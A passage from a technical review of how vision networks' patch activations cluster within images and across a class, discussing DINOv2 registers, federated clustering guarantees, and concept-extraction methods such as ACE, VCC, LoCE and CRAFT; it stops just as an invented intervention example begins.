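The share of variance that lies between images is easy to compute from a class's activations, but the available evidence is less direct. It comes mostly from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the patch vectors of individual images. PCA finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Although the vectors have 768 dimensions, a few components explained much of the variation within an image. When the top three components were shown as colours, the maps changed smoothly across the image and followed the outlines of objects.

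Position in the image does not seem to explain this smoothness or most of the variation within an image. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each patch's location from its vector. The decoders were almost perfect in the early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply after layer 8. In the PCA of real images, position matched only intermediate components, typically the third to the fifth, and the maps stayed smooth after the team removed position information.

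They also observed that the maps align across images, with similar objects getting similar colours, and concluded that the vectors encode more than differences within one image. This is some evidence for shared clusters, but it is a visual judgement and may not reveal offsets between images. PCA first subtracts the mean, so running it on each image separately, as Fel and colleagues did for some of their maps, removes each image's offset. Two images could then have matching colours even if their vectors were far apart.

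Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) measured consistency more quantitatively in *DINO-Tok*. They used PCA to rank the channels of a DINO model by importance for each of 1,300 ImageNet photographs of rulers, which varied in colour, material and background. Channel 755 came first in 1,298 of them. The photographs were probably training images, not validation images as they state, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class.

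The ranking shows which channel dominates, but not its value on the ruler or the background. The same channel could dominate in every image while its average value differed greatly between images, and the class clustering would then split along that channel. The result also does not show that channel 755 is related to rulers, since it might dominate for other classes too. In a further test on crops of one photograph, the dominant channel stayed the same when the crop kept the ruler and enough of its surroundings, but changed to 616 for a crop around an eye and to 219 for a crop of a finger. The dominant direction therefore depends on how much of the image each part fills, which is also why subtracting the mean is risky.

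*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closest to the variance decomposition needed here. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images to write each patch vector as a sum of three terms:

x = overall mean + mean effect of the position + remainder.

The positional effect at a grid position is the average vector there over all images, minus the overall mean. The paper calls the remainder "content", and linear decoders predicted a patch's position from it no better than chance.

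Removing the positional effect before comparing clusterings would be useful. All images share this effect, so it can make both clusterings separate the left of a picture from the right, for example. Agreement and reuse would then both look high for reasons unrelated to birds. However, photographs often have sky at the top, so the average across images at each position also contains some image content.

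The image offset stays in the remainder because it differs between images. Averaging the remainder over all positions of each image then isolates the offset. Because every image has the same grid, the total variance splits exactly into parts for position, the image and everything else. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* mentions conditioning on the image or the class as future work.

A patch vector can also depend on what is elsewhere in the picture. Fel and colleagues extracted features from DINOv2 and call some of them "Elsewhere" concepts. One of these, for the class "rabbit", is active on patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it disappears if the rabbit is removed from the image. Grass next to a rabbit therefore has a different vector from the same grass without one. This has little effect on a class clustering of rabbit photographs, because nearly all the backgrounds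 have the feature. A clustering of several classes together, however, could separate the grass behind rabbits from the grass behind foxes.

### Artefact tokens and registers

Large vision transformers have another source of image-specific vectors. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model are roughly ten times as long as the others. These vectors, also called high-norm or artefact tokens, occur mostly on plain background patches that closely resemble their neighbours.

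Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers to test what the long vectors contain. A classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal vector and 22.8% of the time from a long one. Long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for identifying the whole image. On bird photographs labelled by species, a classifier was right 84.9% of the time using a single long vector, compared with 18.6% using a single normal one. They interpret this to mean that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

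A patch of empty sky can therefore have a vector that mainly reflects the species of the bird. Such patches also strongly influence the clustering. If 2% of the vectors lie ten times as far from the mean as the rest, they contribute about two thirds of the total squared distance. K-means will tend to give them their own clusters in both the image clustering and the class clustering, so the two would agree on these positions even though the clusters would not show a part of the scene. Since the vectors differ between species, the class clustering might also use several of its ten clusters on them. Dividing each vector by its length reduces the influence of these patches but does not remove the information about the whole image.

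Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training networks with a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch. The long patch vectors disappeared. With DINOv2, the score of an algorithm that finds objects from patch vectors then rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and adds registers to already trained networks without retraining them.

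Registers may also hold some of the information that would otherwise appear as an image offset. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that were active only on the registers. The ones they inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Other features may still encode such information in the patch vectors. Comparing the variance between image means in the same network with and without registers would test whether registers reduce the offset.

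A network's size does not reliably predict whether it has the problem. Darcet and colleagues saw long vectors only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the analysis on more networks and also found long vectors in small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, but not in the original DINO or the base-size DINOv2. A histogram of a network's vector lengths would show whether it has them. The ResNet18 in the bird experiment is convolutional, so these findings about transformers do not apply to it directly.

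### Continuous variation and arbitrary borders

The smooth maps of Fel and colleagues pose a different problem because their vectors change gradually. K-means would still divide them, as with the continuous band in the radio network, and the location of the border depends on which other vectors are in the pool.

Suppose the vectors of one image are spread evenly from 0 to 8, and those of another from 4 to 12. With K = 2, clustering each image separately splits the first at 4 and the second at 8. The class clustering splits the pooled vectors at 6, which moves a quarter of each image's vectors to the other cluster. The ARI is only about 0.25 for each image, although neither clustering is wrong. If both images covered the same range, all the splits would coincide and agreement would be perfect, even though the vectors would still not form separate groups.

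Fel and colleagues propose that patch vectors are mixtures of a limited number of landmark vectors, which they call archetypes. For example, a patch might combine the "rabbit" archetype from a set of animals with the "brown" archetype from a set of colours. As preliminary support, they show that mixtures of about ten archetypes per image can reconstruct the image's patch vectors at least as accurately as their sparse autoencoder. They stress that other geometries could produce the same results. If they are right, many patches would lie between archetypes, so comparing an image's archetypes with those of its class might be more informative than comparing cluster borders.

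### When separate clusterings add up to the pooled one

Research on federated learning, in which data stay on many separate devices, has produced formal conditions for merging local clusterings. Dennis, Li and Smith (2021), in *Heterogeneity for the Win*, analyse a method called k-FED. It was designed for devices such as phones, but each image can play the role of a device:

1. Cluster each image separately and keep only the cluster means.
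2. Start with the means from one image. Repeatedly add the mean that is farthest from those already chosen, until there are as many as the desired number of shared clusters.
3. Assign every image's cluster means to the nearest chosen mean. Each position takes the shared label of its image cluster.

Their theorem assumes that the pool has a correct clustering and states when k-FED will recover it. For two clusters r and s that occur together in at least one image, the means must satisfy

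‖μᵣ − μₛ‖ ≥ c √m₀ (Δᵣ + Δₛ), where Δᵣ = k′ ‖A − C‖ / √nᵣ.

Here k′ is the largest number of clusters in any one image, and nᵣ is the size of cluster r. The matrix A contains the vectors and C contains the mean of each vector's cluster, so ‖A − C‖ measures the spread around the cluster means in the direction of greatest spread. The number m₀ is large if a cluster is divided among many images, because each image that contains the cluster must hold at least 1/m₀ of it. If c is large enough, the fraction of vectors that k-FED misplaces is at most on the order of 1/c².

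Clusters that never occur in the same image, such as sea and forest, need less separation because no image's clustering has to separate them. Dennis and colleagues show that this can make the problem easier if the number of clusters in each image is at most the square root of the total number. With ten class clusters, the limit would be three per image, which is fewer than the five in the bird experiment.

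The guarantee requires far too much separation between clusters to apply to the bird images. Suppose 800 images contain ten clusters of equal size, each image has five of them, and each cluster is divided evenly among 400 images. With c = 100, the value in the proof, the means of two clusters in the same image would have to be about 63,000 standard deviations apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations k-FED also worked with much smaller values of c. On real data sets of handwriting and text, Dennis and colleagues found much less separation than the theorem requires. Even so, k-FED came closer to the reference clustering when each device held only a few clusters than when the data were distributed at random.

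The condition also explains why image offsets are harmful. An offset moves a part's vectors away from the mean they share with the same part in other images. This increases ‖A − C‖ without moving the means of different parts further apart. In the sky-and-bird example with an offset of 5, the shared means of sky and bird are 2 apart, but every vector is 2.5 from its own mean. If k-FED starts from image 1 and looks for two clusters, it puts the sky of image 1 in one cluster and everything else in the other. Clustering each image separately and merging the results therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

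The hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Teh, Jordan, Beal and Blei introduced in 2006, takes a different approach. It is a statistical model for groups of data that share clusters in different proportions, and it estimates the number of clusters from the data. Applied to photographs, it would treat each image as a group. The model has a common list of clusters with overall shares β₁, β₂ and so on, and each image draws its own shares from these. The share of cluster k in an image has mean βₖ and variance

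βₖ(1 − βₖ) / (1 + α),

where α controls how similar the images are. If a cluster covers 20% of the pool, its share of an image has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points at α = 99 and 18 points at α = 4. A small α therefore allows for a class in which some images are mostly sky and others have none.

This fits the close-up and the distant bird well, because the model allows unequal proportions and doesn't require subtracting image means. But the standard version assumes that a cluster has the same distribution of vectors in every image. In the sky-and-bird example, with tightly grouped vectors and an offset of 5, it would probably find four clusters, each in only one image. Adding an offset for each image to the model could put the two skies in the same cluster, if enough images contain several of the shared parts.

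## Methods that connect image-level and class-level concepts

k-FED groups the vectors of each image first and merges the groups afterwards. Several methods for interpreting image networks work in the same order, while others learn concepts from a whole class and then look for them in each image. The order matters because it rules out some kinds of disagreement between the two levels in advance.

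### Colour regions clustered over a class

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which starts from 50 training images of a class. It divides each image into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with grey, and clusters the segments' activations by k-means with K = 25. The 40 segments nearest to each cluster centre serve as examples.

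ACE then discards some clusters, and keeps one only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images (here, more than 50).
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are images (here, more than 100).

These sizes must refer to the clusters before the cut to 40 segments, because otherwise no cluster could meet the second or third condition.

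The filter is meant to remove clusters such as the grass from a single image, but the third condition sets no minimum number of images. Fifty images with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, so the 25 clusters have 290 on average, almost three times the third condition's threshold of 100. An average cluster therefore passes however few images it comes from, so in practice the filter tests reuse across images only for small clusters. A single photograph of a lawn, for example, could supply more than 100 grass segments.

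ACE also discards at least 86% of its segments, since at most 1,000 of the 7,250 can remain as examples. The share of image area that the concepts miss may differ, because the segments overlap and the 750 coarsest alone cover every image once. The paper doesn't report the number of clusters or the area removed, so the share of a typical image that its concepts cover is unknown.

Thirty people tested the remaining concepts. They correctly picked the odd one out of six pictures 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. The concepts scored well on coherence, but the examples came from the centres of clusters that had passed the filter. The results also don't show how well the concepts describe a whole image.

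Two of ACE's results show how its design affects which image regions count as the same concept. It put two car windows in one concept although one was twice as large as the other, probably because it enlarges every segment to the same size. In another class, it found three concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean. The ocean might be a single region within one photograph, so here the class clustering separates images rather than parts of an image. The paper leaves open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently. Image offsets, such as those from different lighting, could produce the same split.

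ACE can't fully test within-image agreement, because it clusters whole segments. A class cluster can combine several segments of an image but can't split one, so completeness at any one resolution is always 1 and only homogeneity can reveal a disagreement. For example, if a photograph has four equal segments, two of sky, one of bird and one of branch, and the class clustering puts only the two sky segments together, homogeneity is 0.75 and completeness is 1. The same limit applies to k-FED and any other method that assigns whole image regions to class clusters.

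Superpixels follow colour, so a close match between a superpixel and a class cluster would show only that the network represents a colour region as a unit. It would not show that two clusterings of the network's activations agree.

### The same concepts with a score for each image

Li and colleagues' CONE-SHAP finds concepts in almost the same way as ACE, by dividing images into superpixels of three sizes and clustering them across the class, but it measures the concepts' importance differently. Earlier methods gave a concept one score for the whole class, so a steering wheel counted as equally important in every picture of a car, including pictures without one. CONE-SHAP scores the segments of each image separately and averages over the images to get the class score.

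The scores are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the players are the N segments of an image. The value v(S) of a set of segments is the drop in the network's score for the class when they are removed. The Shapley value of segment i is

φ(i) = (1/N) Σₖ [1 / C(N−1, k−1)] Σ (v(S) − v(S without i)),

where the inner sum runs over all sets S of size k that contain i, and C(N−1, k−1) is the number of such sets.

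Li and colleagues use a guitar to explain why they score image segments with Shapley values, which account for how segments work together. The strings matter, but without the body the network can't tell a guitar from a violin. A part's Shapley value here is the average of the drop in the guitar score when it is removed first and the further drop when it is removed second. If removing the strings lowers the score by 1, removing the body lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 6, the strings get ½(1 + 4) = 2.5 and the body gets ½(2 + 5) = 3.5. An exact calculation covers every possible set of segments, and 50 segments form more than 10¹⁵ sets, so CONE-SHAP considers only a segment's neighbours, meaning the segments next to it and those that resemble it.

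A concept's importance can differ between an image and its class in a way the segmentations don't show. Suppose steering wheels have an importance of 3 in a third of the car pictures and count as 0 in the rest, where they don't appear. The class score averages to 1, but no image has that score, even if the clustering found every steering wheel correctly. How importance varies within a class is therefore a separate question from whether two clusterings divide an image in the same way.

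Li and colleagues also propose three measures of quality, all of which evaluate the importance scores. The first tests whether important concepts resemble the images they come from, the second whether the scores are clearly different from one another, and the third whether removing important concepts changes the output most. None measures whether the concepts cover an image or whether an image's own grouping would produce the same concepts.

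### Activations clustered twice

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, replace the colour regions with regions from the network's own activations. Their method draws a diagram of the concepts in several layers and of how strongly each contributes to concepts in later layers. Finding the concepts takes five steps:

1. Divide each image into segments by clustering the position vectors of the deepest chosen layer, with the number of segments set by the silhouette.
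2. Divide each of these segments further using the next shallower layer, and continue down to the shallowest.
3. Cut out every segment, set everything around it to zero, and run it through the network again. Average the activations over all positions to get one vector per segment.
4. For each layer, cluster the segment vectors of all 50 images of the class by k-means with K = 25.
5. Remove clusters that are too small.

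VCC's first two steps produce an image clustering and its fourth produces a class clustering, so it comes closer than ACE to the comparison in the bird experiment. But the two clusterings use different vectors. Kowal and colleagues run each segment through the network alone because its original activations may include information from the surroundings. This would also remove any part of an image offset that comes from the surroundings. A segment that seemed distinct in its image might then land in an unexpected class cluster only because its activations change without the context.

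The table gives rough estimates of how many segments and clusters were involved for ResNet50, with layers taken from its four main blocks. The mean segment size and the number of concepts kept are published averages. The other columns are calculated from these averages and the pruning formula.

| Block | Mean segment size | Segments per image | Segments per cluster at K = 25 | Pruning threshold | Concepts kept |
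|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 23.8 | 48 | 32 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.4 | 17 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 23.9% | 4.2 | 8 | 11 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 47.9% | 2.1 | 4 | 9 | 3.0 |

From block 4 to block 2, the number of segments almost exactly doubles at each step. Silhouette selection can't give fewer than two clusters, so the fewest segments that could be requested are two in block 4, four in block 3 and eight in block 2. In ResNet50, the selection seems to have given the minimum nearly every time. If so, the image clustering in the last block mostly divides the image into two parts, often the object and its background. Agreement on such a division would be easy to reach and would be little evidence of agreement on heads, eyes or feathers.

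VCC's segments grow with depth, while ACE's cover about 2% of the image at every layer. VCC creates each layer's segments by dividing those of the next deeper layer, so they would be smaller in shallower layers whatever the activations were. Kowal and colleagues say they expected this pattern by design, but they also present it as support for their method because deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image.

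The pruning rule removes clusters with fewer than

Y = −102 + 217 / (1 + e^(−0.0004t))

images. The paper doesn't define t, but the threshold is meant to adapt to the number of segments in a layer, so t is presumably that number. "Images" could mean either source photographs or image segments. If it means segments, the rule doesn't test reuse at all, because one photograph could supply many of them.

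Under either reading, block 4 has about 104 segments, so at most 11 clusters could reach the threshold of about 9. On average, only 3 of the 25 clusters appeared in the final diagram, compared with about 10 of 25 in block 1. Kowal and colleagues conclude that deeper layers use fewer concepts. That may be true, but the pruning rule alone would produce part of the decline, since the threshold is below the average cluster size in block 1 and twice the average in block 4. Their significance test on the connections between layers may also have removed some concepts. The paper doesn't report how many segments the removed clusters contained.

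One of their examples combines perfect division within images with limited reuse. In GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, the last layer had separate concepts for blue jays and for other jays. Each photograph of a jay has a region for the bird, but the class clustering assigns that region to one of two clusters depending on the species, so the low count of images per cluster is correct here.

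### One vector for each image of a labelled concept

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* starts from concepts that people have already labelled. Its usual comparison is Net2Vec, which fits one vector to all images of a concept. The vector assigns a weight to each channel, and the weighted sum of the channels at a position should be positive where the concept appears and negative elsewhere. The local method fits a separate vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each image and examines how these vectors are distributed.

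For an image with a labelled mask, such as the outline of a car, let c be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Let a be the position vector, enlarged to a 100 × 100 grid, and let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·a)), which lies between 0 and 1. The fit looks for the vector v that maximises the average over the grid of

α·p·c + (1 − α)(1 − p)(1 − c),

where α is the share of the grid outside the mask. This weighting prevents a large background from outweighing a small object. (The paper prints the expression as a loss to be minimised, without the minus sign this would need.) Every fit starts from a vector of zeros and runs for 50 rounds.

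The main experiments use 3,212 such vectors from 2,382 COCO photographs, covering six networks and 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals. Ward linkage then builds a tree from the vectors. Each image contributes one vector per labelled category, so the tree groups images of a concept rather than positions within an image.

For trees that mix several categories, the paper proposes an adaptive cut. It starts with the whole tree and stops at a branch if more than 80% of the branch's vectors belong to one category, or if the branch holds fewer than 5% of all vectors. Otherwise it moves on to the branch's two parts. The height of the cut can therefore vary across the tree, which a fixed K doesn't allow.

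On COCO, the procedure gave between 17 and 21 clusters on average for every network and layer, and on Pascal VOC it gave between 24 and 28. Much of the similarity between these counts, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness, comes from the 5% limit. If no branch were ever pure enough, the procedure would continue until every cluster held less than 5% of the vectors, which takes at least 21 clusters in any network.

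Purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category of their cluster, is more informative. On COCO, it ranged from 0.22 in the last layer of DETR, an object detector, to 0.61 in the last layer of SWIN, a vision transformer. Random clusters of 50 vectors from 19 equally common categories would have a purity of about 0.12, so the networks separate the categories to some extent. But the category labels determine where the cut stops, and even so, many clusters are mixed.

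Some of the mixing comes from the labels. Vectors for cars, trucks and buses often clustered together, partly because COCO sometimes labels the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. The truck category also includes vans, pickups and semi-trailers. A single vector for "truck" would hide both problems. Vectors for categories the network had never been trained on clustered with those for similar categories. For example, capybaras were grouped with other animals and sometimes with bears.

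The tree showed finer groups within a single category. In the two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had clusters only for near and middle-distance cars. The paper suggests that this is because the classifiers were trained on photographs with one prominent object and their deep layers have coarse grids. The analysts chose the cuts for these trees by hand, so the number of groups depends partly on their judgment. ACE enlarges small segments and can put large and small car windows in one concept, whereas LoCE keeps the original sizes, and its clusters can separate cars by distance.

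### What the single vector loses

The experiments also measured how much accuracy is lost when image-level vectors are replaced with class-level ones. They compared each labelled mask with the masks from four kinds of vector: the image's own vector, the best-matching cluster mean, the mean of all the vectors for the concept, and the Net2Vec vector. The scores are average intersection over union. The table is ordered from the largest gain of cluster means over Net2Vec to the largest loss.

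| Network and layer | Image's own vector | Best cluster mean | Mean of all vectors | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIN, earlier layer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| DETR, second encoder block | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet, last layer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| ViT, last layer | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SWIN, last layer | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Cluster means beat Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 combinations of network and layer, but by only 0.03 on average over all 17. They beat the mean of all vectors every time, by 0.19 on average. The cluster means and the overall mean are averages of the same vectors, so this is good evidence that averaging over a whole concept loses information. The comparison with Net2Vec is weaker evidence against representing a concept with a single vector, since a vector trained on all images at once can do much better than an average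 of separately trained ones.

If "best-matching" means the cluster mean that best fits the image's labelled mask, the cluster means also have an advantage in both comparisons, because they get several attempts at each image and the others get one. Choosing the cluster without using the mask would remove this advantage.

In the last layer of ViT, the vectors fitted to single images did no better on average than Net2Vec. In principle they should do at least as well, because the Net2Vec vector is a possible solution for every image, so the equal average suggests that many fits stopped short of the best solution. In a preliminary test on 950 samples, 10% of the fits in that layer failed completely, with no overlap between the predicted and labelled masks. Some of the spread among the vectors may therefore come from imperfect fitting rather than from different versions of a concept.

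The vectors can also differ between images because each one separates a concept from the background of its own image. The following invented example with two channels shows this.

| Vector | On the cat (1, 1) | On the sofa (1, 0) | On the grass (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2), fitted to a cat on a sofa | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (2, −1), fitted to a cat on grass | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the mean of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

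Each of the first two vectors works for its own image but fails on the other image's background. Their mean is positive everywhere, so it marks both images entirely as cat. No other single vector would work for both images. The first weight must be negative for the result on the sofa to be negative, and the second must be negative for the result on the grass to be negative, but then the result on the cat is negative too.

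But the cat has the same activations in both images. K-means on the pooled position vectors with K = 3 would put the cat in one cluster and the sofa and the grass in two others. The single vector fails here because of the surroundings, not because there are different kinds of cat. Surroundings may also explain some of the sub-concepts in the experiments. The vectors for "person" formed small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, which differ in their surroundings as well as in pose and clothing.

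*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* acknowledges this sensitivity to context and considers it useful for finding similar scenes. It suggests placing the same object on many backgrounds and fitting one vector to all of them. If the near and distant cars still formed separate clusters, the difference would have to come from the cars themselves. Even without that test, LoCE provides the strongest evidence among these methods that a single class-level vector can hide both different versions of a concept and confusion between categories. It provides weaker evidence about clusters of position vectors, which don't depend on the background in the same way.

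### Class concepts first

CRAFT, one of the methods that Boubekki and colleagues ran on the same birds, works in the opposite direction. It takes crops from many images of a class, runs them through the network, and stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

The columns of W are the concepts, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. To explain a single image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and computes only new coefficients. For a position vector a, these are the non-negative numbers u that minimise ‖a − Wu‖².

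CRAFT represents each concept by the same vector in every image, which avoids the labelling problem of separate clusterings. But this also means that the explanation of an image can contain only class concepts. CRAFT's heat maps therefore agree with its class concepts by construction, whatever the image shows, so the agreement is not evidence about the network.

For example, suppose a layer has three channels and the class has two concepts, sky at (1, 0, 0) and bird at (0, 1, 0). One photograph has a watermark whose position vector is (0, 1, 3). The best coefficients for it are 0 for sky and 1 for bird. An ordinary bird position at (0, 1, 0) gets the same coefficients, so the heat map shows the watermark as bird at full strength. Clustering the positions in that photograph alone would easily separate the two.

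The disagreement is still present in the residual a − Wu, which is (0, 0, 3) for the watermark and zero for the bird. The class concepts leave nine tenths of the watermark's squared length unexplained. Displaying the residual for each position next to the heat maps would show which regions the class concepts don't describe. It would not reveal every disagreement, since an image's own clustering could also divide a region that the class concepts reconstruct well.

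CRAFT also has a recursive step, which searches earlier layers for sub-concepts in the images that activate a concept most. This can split a concept that is too broad. It is less likely to help with the watermark, because the images that activate "bird" most strongly may not contain the watermark.

A class clustering by k-means has the same limitation when used alone, because it assigns every position to the nearest class centre, however distant. The bird experiment avoided agreement by construction because NAVE computed the image clustering separately. A similar test for CRAFT could factorize each image on its own, pair the resulting heat maps with those from the class concepts, and correlate them. The correlations would need a baseline from other images of the class, for the same reasons as before.

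### Segments that match no class concept

When a method divides each image into segments first, some segments will fit no class cluster well. These segments could reveal where image-level and class-level concepts disagree, but this information is mostly used to clean up the concepts. Discarding clusters that come from few images also guarantees that the remaining clusters recur, so the final concepts are common in the class partly because of this filter.

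ACE includes unmatched segments again when it tests the importance of concepts. It assigns every segment of 1,000 new images to the concept with the most similar examples, even if the segment resembles none of them. Removing the five most important concepts then makes the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. This shows that the removed regions matter to the network, but some of them may have little to do with the concept they were assigned to.

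The ACE paper reports part of a useful measurement. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, and an inspection of 50 training images found a jersey in 48 of them. The missing part is the number of these images that have a segment in the jersey cluster. A count of 46 would mean that the cluster covers nearly all the images with jerseys, while 20 would mean that many jerseys had been assigned to other clusters or discarded.

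Kowal and colleagues come closer to examining mismatches when they study wrong predictions. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They divided the photograph into segments and compared each with the concepts of both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but most segments, including the folding hood and the background, were closest to rickshaw concepts. The network also classified a church as a vault. The door matched church concepts, while its surroundings matched vault concepts. Two misclassified images don't show how often segments of correctly classified images fit another class better.

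LoCE's search for outliers is the most direct way of examining images that don't fit their class. It adds up each vector's distances to all other vectors of the same category, then inspects the images with the largest totals. Some had faulty masks, such as a capybara with only its outline marked. Others showed only a small part of the object, such as a hand labelled as a person, or placed the object in an unusual setting. An image's vector can therefore be far from the others in its class because of a labelling error, a partial view or the background, and only inspecting the image shows which. The paper shows the ten most extreme cases per category but doesn't estimate how common each cause is.

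Counting the mismatches would require a threshold distance beyond which a segment no longer belongs to any class concept. The analyst could set it using images from another class. They would compute the class clusters from half of the bird images, then measure how far segments from the remaining bird images and from aeroplane images lie from the nearest bird cluster centre. The threshold could be the distance that 95% of the aeroplane segments exceed, so a bird segment beyond it would be in the same range as most aeroplane segments. The share of each bird image covered by such segments would measure how much of it the class concepts miss. Sky appears in both classes and would lower the threshold, so it would be sensible to leave plain backgrounds out of the aeroplane sample.

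## What agreement would and would not show about learned concepts

Suppose someone repeats the bird experiment with scores and baselines and finds that the image clusterings agree well with the class clustering. How well this result supports a claim about a cluster depends on the claim. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about a cluster | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
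| It is not an accident of one image | Agreement above a baseline of realistic but unrelated maps |
| Its name also fits new images | Reuse across images, and a check of the name on images left out of the clustering |
| Training produced it | A comparison with the same network before training |
| The network uses it for its prediction | An intervention on the activations |

Agreement directly supports only the weakest claim. If clustering 800 bird images together separates a head from the sky in the same place as clustering that photograph alone, the division persists when the other 799 images are added. The class cluster could still appear only in that photograph, just as each of the six clusters in the three-image example appeared in only one image. Applying a cluster's name to other images therefore requires evidence that the cluster is reused across images, as well as agreement.

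The name is a human judgement and needs its own test. One person could name each class cluster from patches in half of the images, and other people could then judge whether the name fits random patches from the other half. If 57 of 60 patches from different images fit the name, it fits between 86% and 98% of such patches, at 95% confidence. The patches should be random because those nearest the cluster centre, which ACE used for its human tests, tend to fit best. The judges could also check how many patches outside the cluster fit the name. A description such as "heads, eyes, tails and watermarks" might pass both checks for class cluster 8 without describing what people would call one concept.

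### Whether training produced the cluster

A network with random weights also tends to give similar vectors to similar patches, so clustering its activations can produce regions that follow colour and texture. Boubekki and colleagues measured the effect of training on their object-finding task, using five clusters per photograph. The table gives the share of photographs in which the best-fitting segment located an object. SLIC is a superpixel algorithm that doesn't use a network.

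| Source of the segments | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet | 68.7% | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| ViT-S/16 trained on STL-10 | 44.2% | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| ViT-S/16 trained on chest X-rays | 42.8% | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| ViT-S/16, untrained | 45.2% | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 44.1% | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| SLIC superpixels | 43.1% | 46.0% | 38.5% |

ImageNet training added 16 to 24 percentage points for the small transformer, which is good evidence that training shaped its clusters. But the untrained network still found an object in almost half of the photographs, and it did about as well as the superpixels on the two VOC sets, as expected if its clusters mostly follow colour. The gain from training also depends on the number of clusters, K. Training added 4 to 17 points with three clusters and 21 to 24 with seven.

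Training on STL-10 left the small transformer about level with an untrained one. This result matters most for the birds, because the bird network was also trained on STL-10. However, the bird network was a ResNet18, and convolutional networks usually need fewer images than transformers, so the result may not carry over. The only comparison of trained and untrained ResNet18s uses the photograph of a person in front of a car. The person appeared in the averaged clusterings of an ImageNet-trained network at both K = 5 and K = 10, but never in those of an untrained one.

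The larger transformer, ViT-B/16, scored no better than the untrained small one even after ImageNet training. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that it is too large for the task and has learned spurious concepts, which make the relevant information hard for NAVE to extract. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a transformer of the same size class trained with DINOv2 scored about 64% on all three sets. Training did change the network's weights, so k-means clusters can fail to reflect its effects, and failing to beat an untrained network is only weak evidence that training did nothing. Beating one is still evidence that training contributed to the clusters.

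Agreement between image and class clusterings should also be measured in untrained networks, using several random initialisations of the same architecture. An untrained network could show higher agreement than the trained one. If its vectors mainly follow colour, a dark bird will separate from a pale sky in nearly any pool of vectors, whereas training might make the class clustering group birds in ways that don't appear when any single photograph is clustered. The difference between the trained and untrained agreement scores therefore doesn't measure how much the network has learned.

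Looking in the untrained network for counterparts of individual clusters would be more informative. If one of its class clusters covers nearly the same heads, eyes and watermarks as cluster 8, training was not needed to produce cluster 8. Language models need a similar control. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still got plausible automatic explanations of the features.

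### Whether the network uses the cluster

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grass in a picture of a St Bernard. A "grass" concept may be important for describing the activations without being crucial for recognising the dog. A grass cluster could pass every test described so far and still have no effect on the prediction.

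Testing for an effect requires changing the activations:

1. Run the photograph through the network up to a chosen layer.
2. Replace the position vectors of one cluster, for instance with zeros or with the mean vector of the rest of the image.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the change in the class score.
4. Do the same for random regions of equal size, and compare.

The effect is easy to calculate for the last block of a ResNet, because the network averages that block's vectors over all positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let w be the weights for "bird", n the number of positions, n_C the number in cluster C, and μ_C the cluster's mean. Replacing every vector in the cluster with r gives

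change in score = (n_C / n) · w·(r − μ_C).

The change grows with the cluster's size, so the random region must be the same size. In the invented example below, an image has 50 positions and the replacement is zero. The evidence at a position is w·x, where x is the vector at that position.

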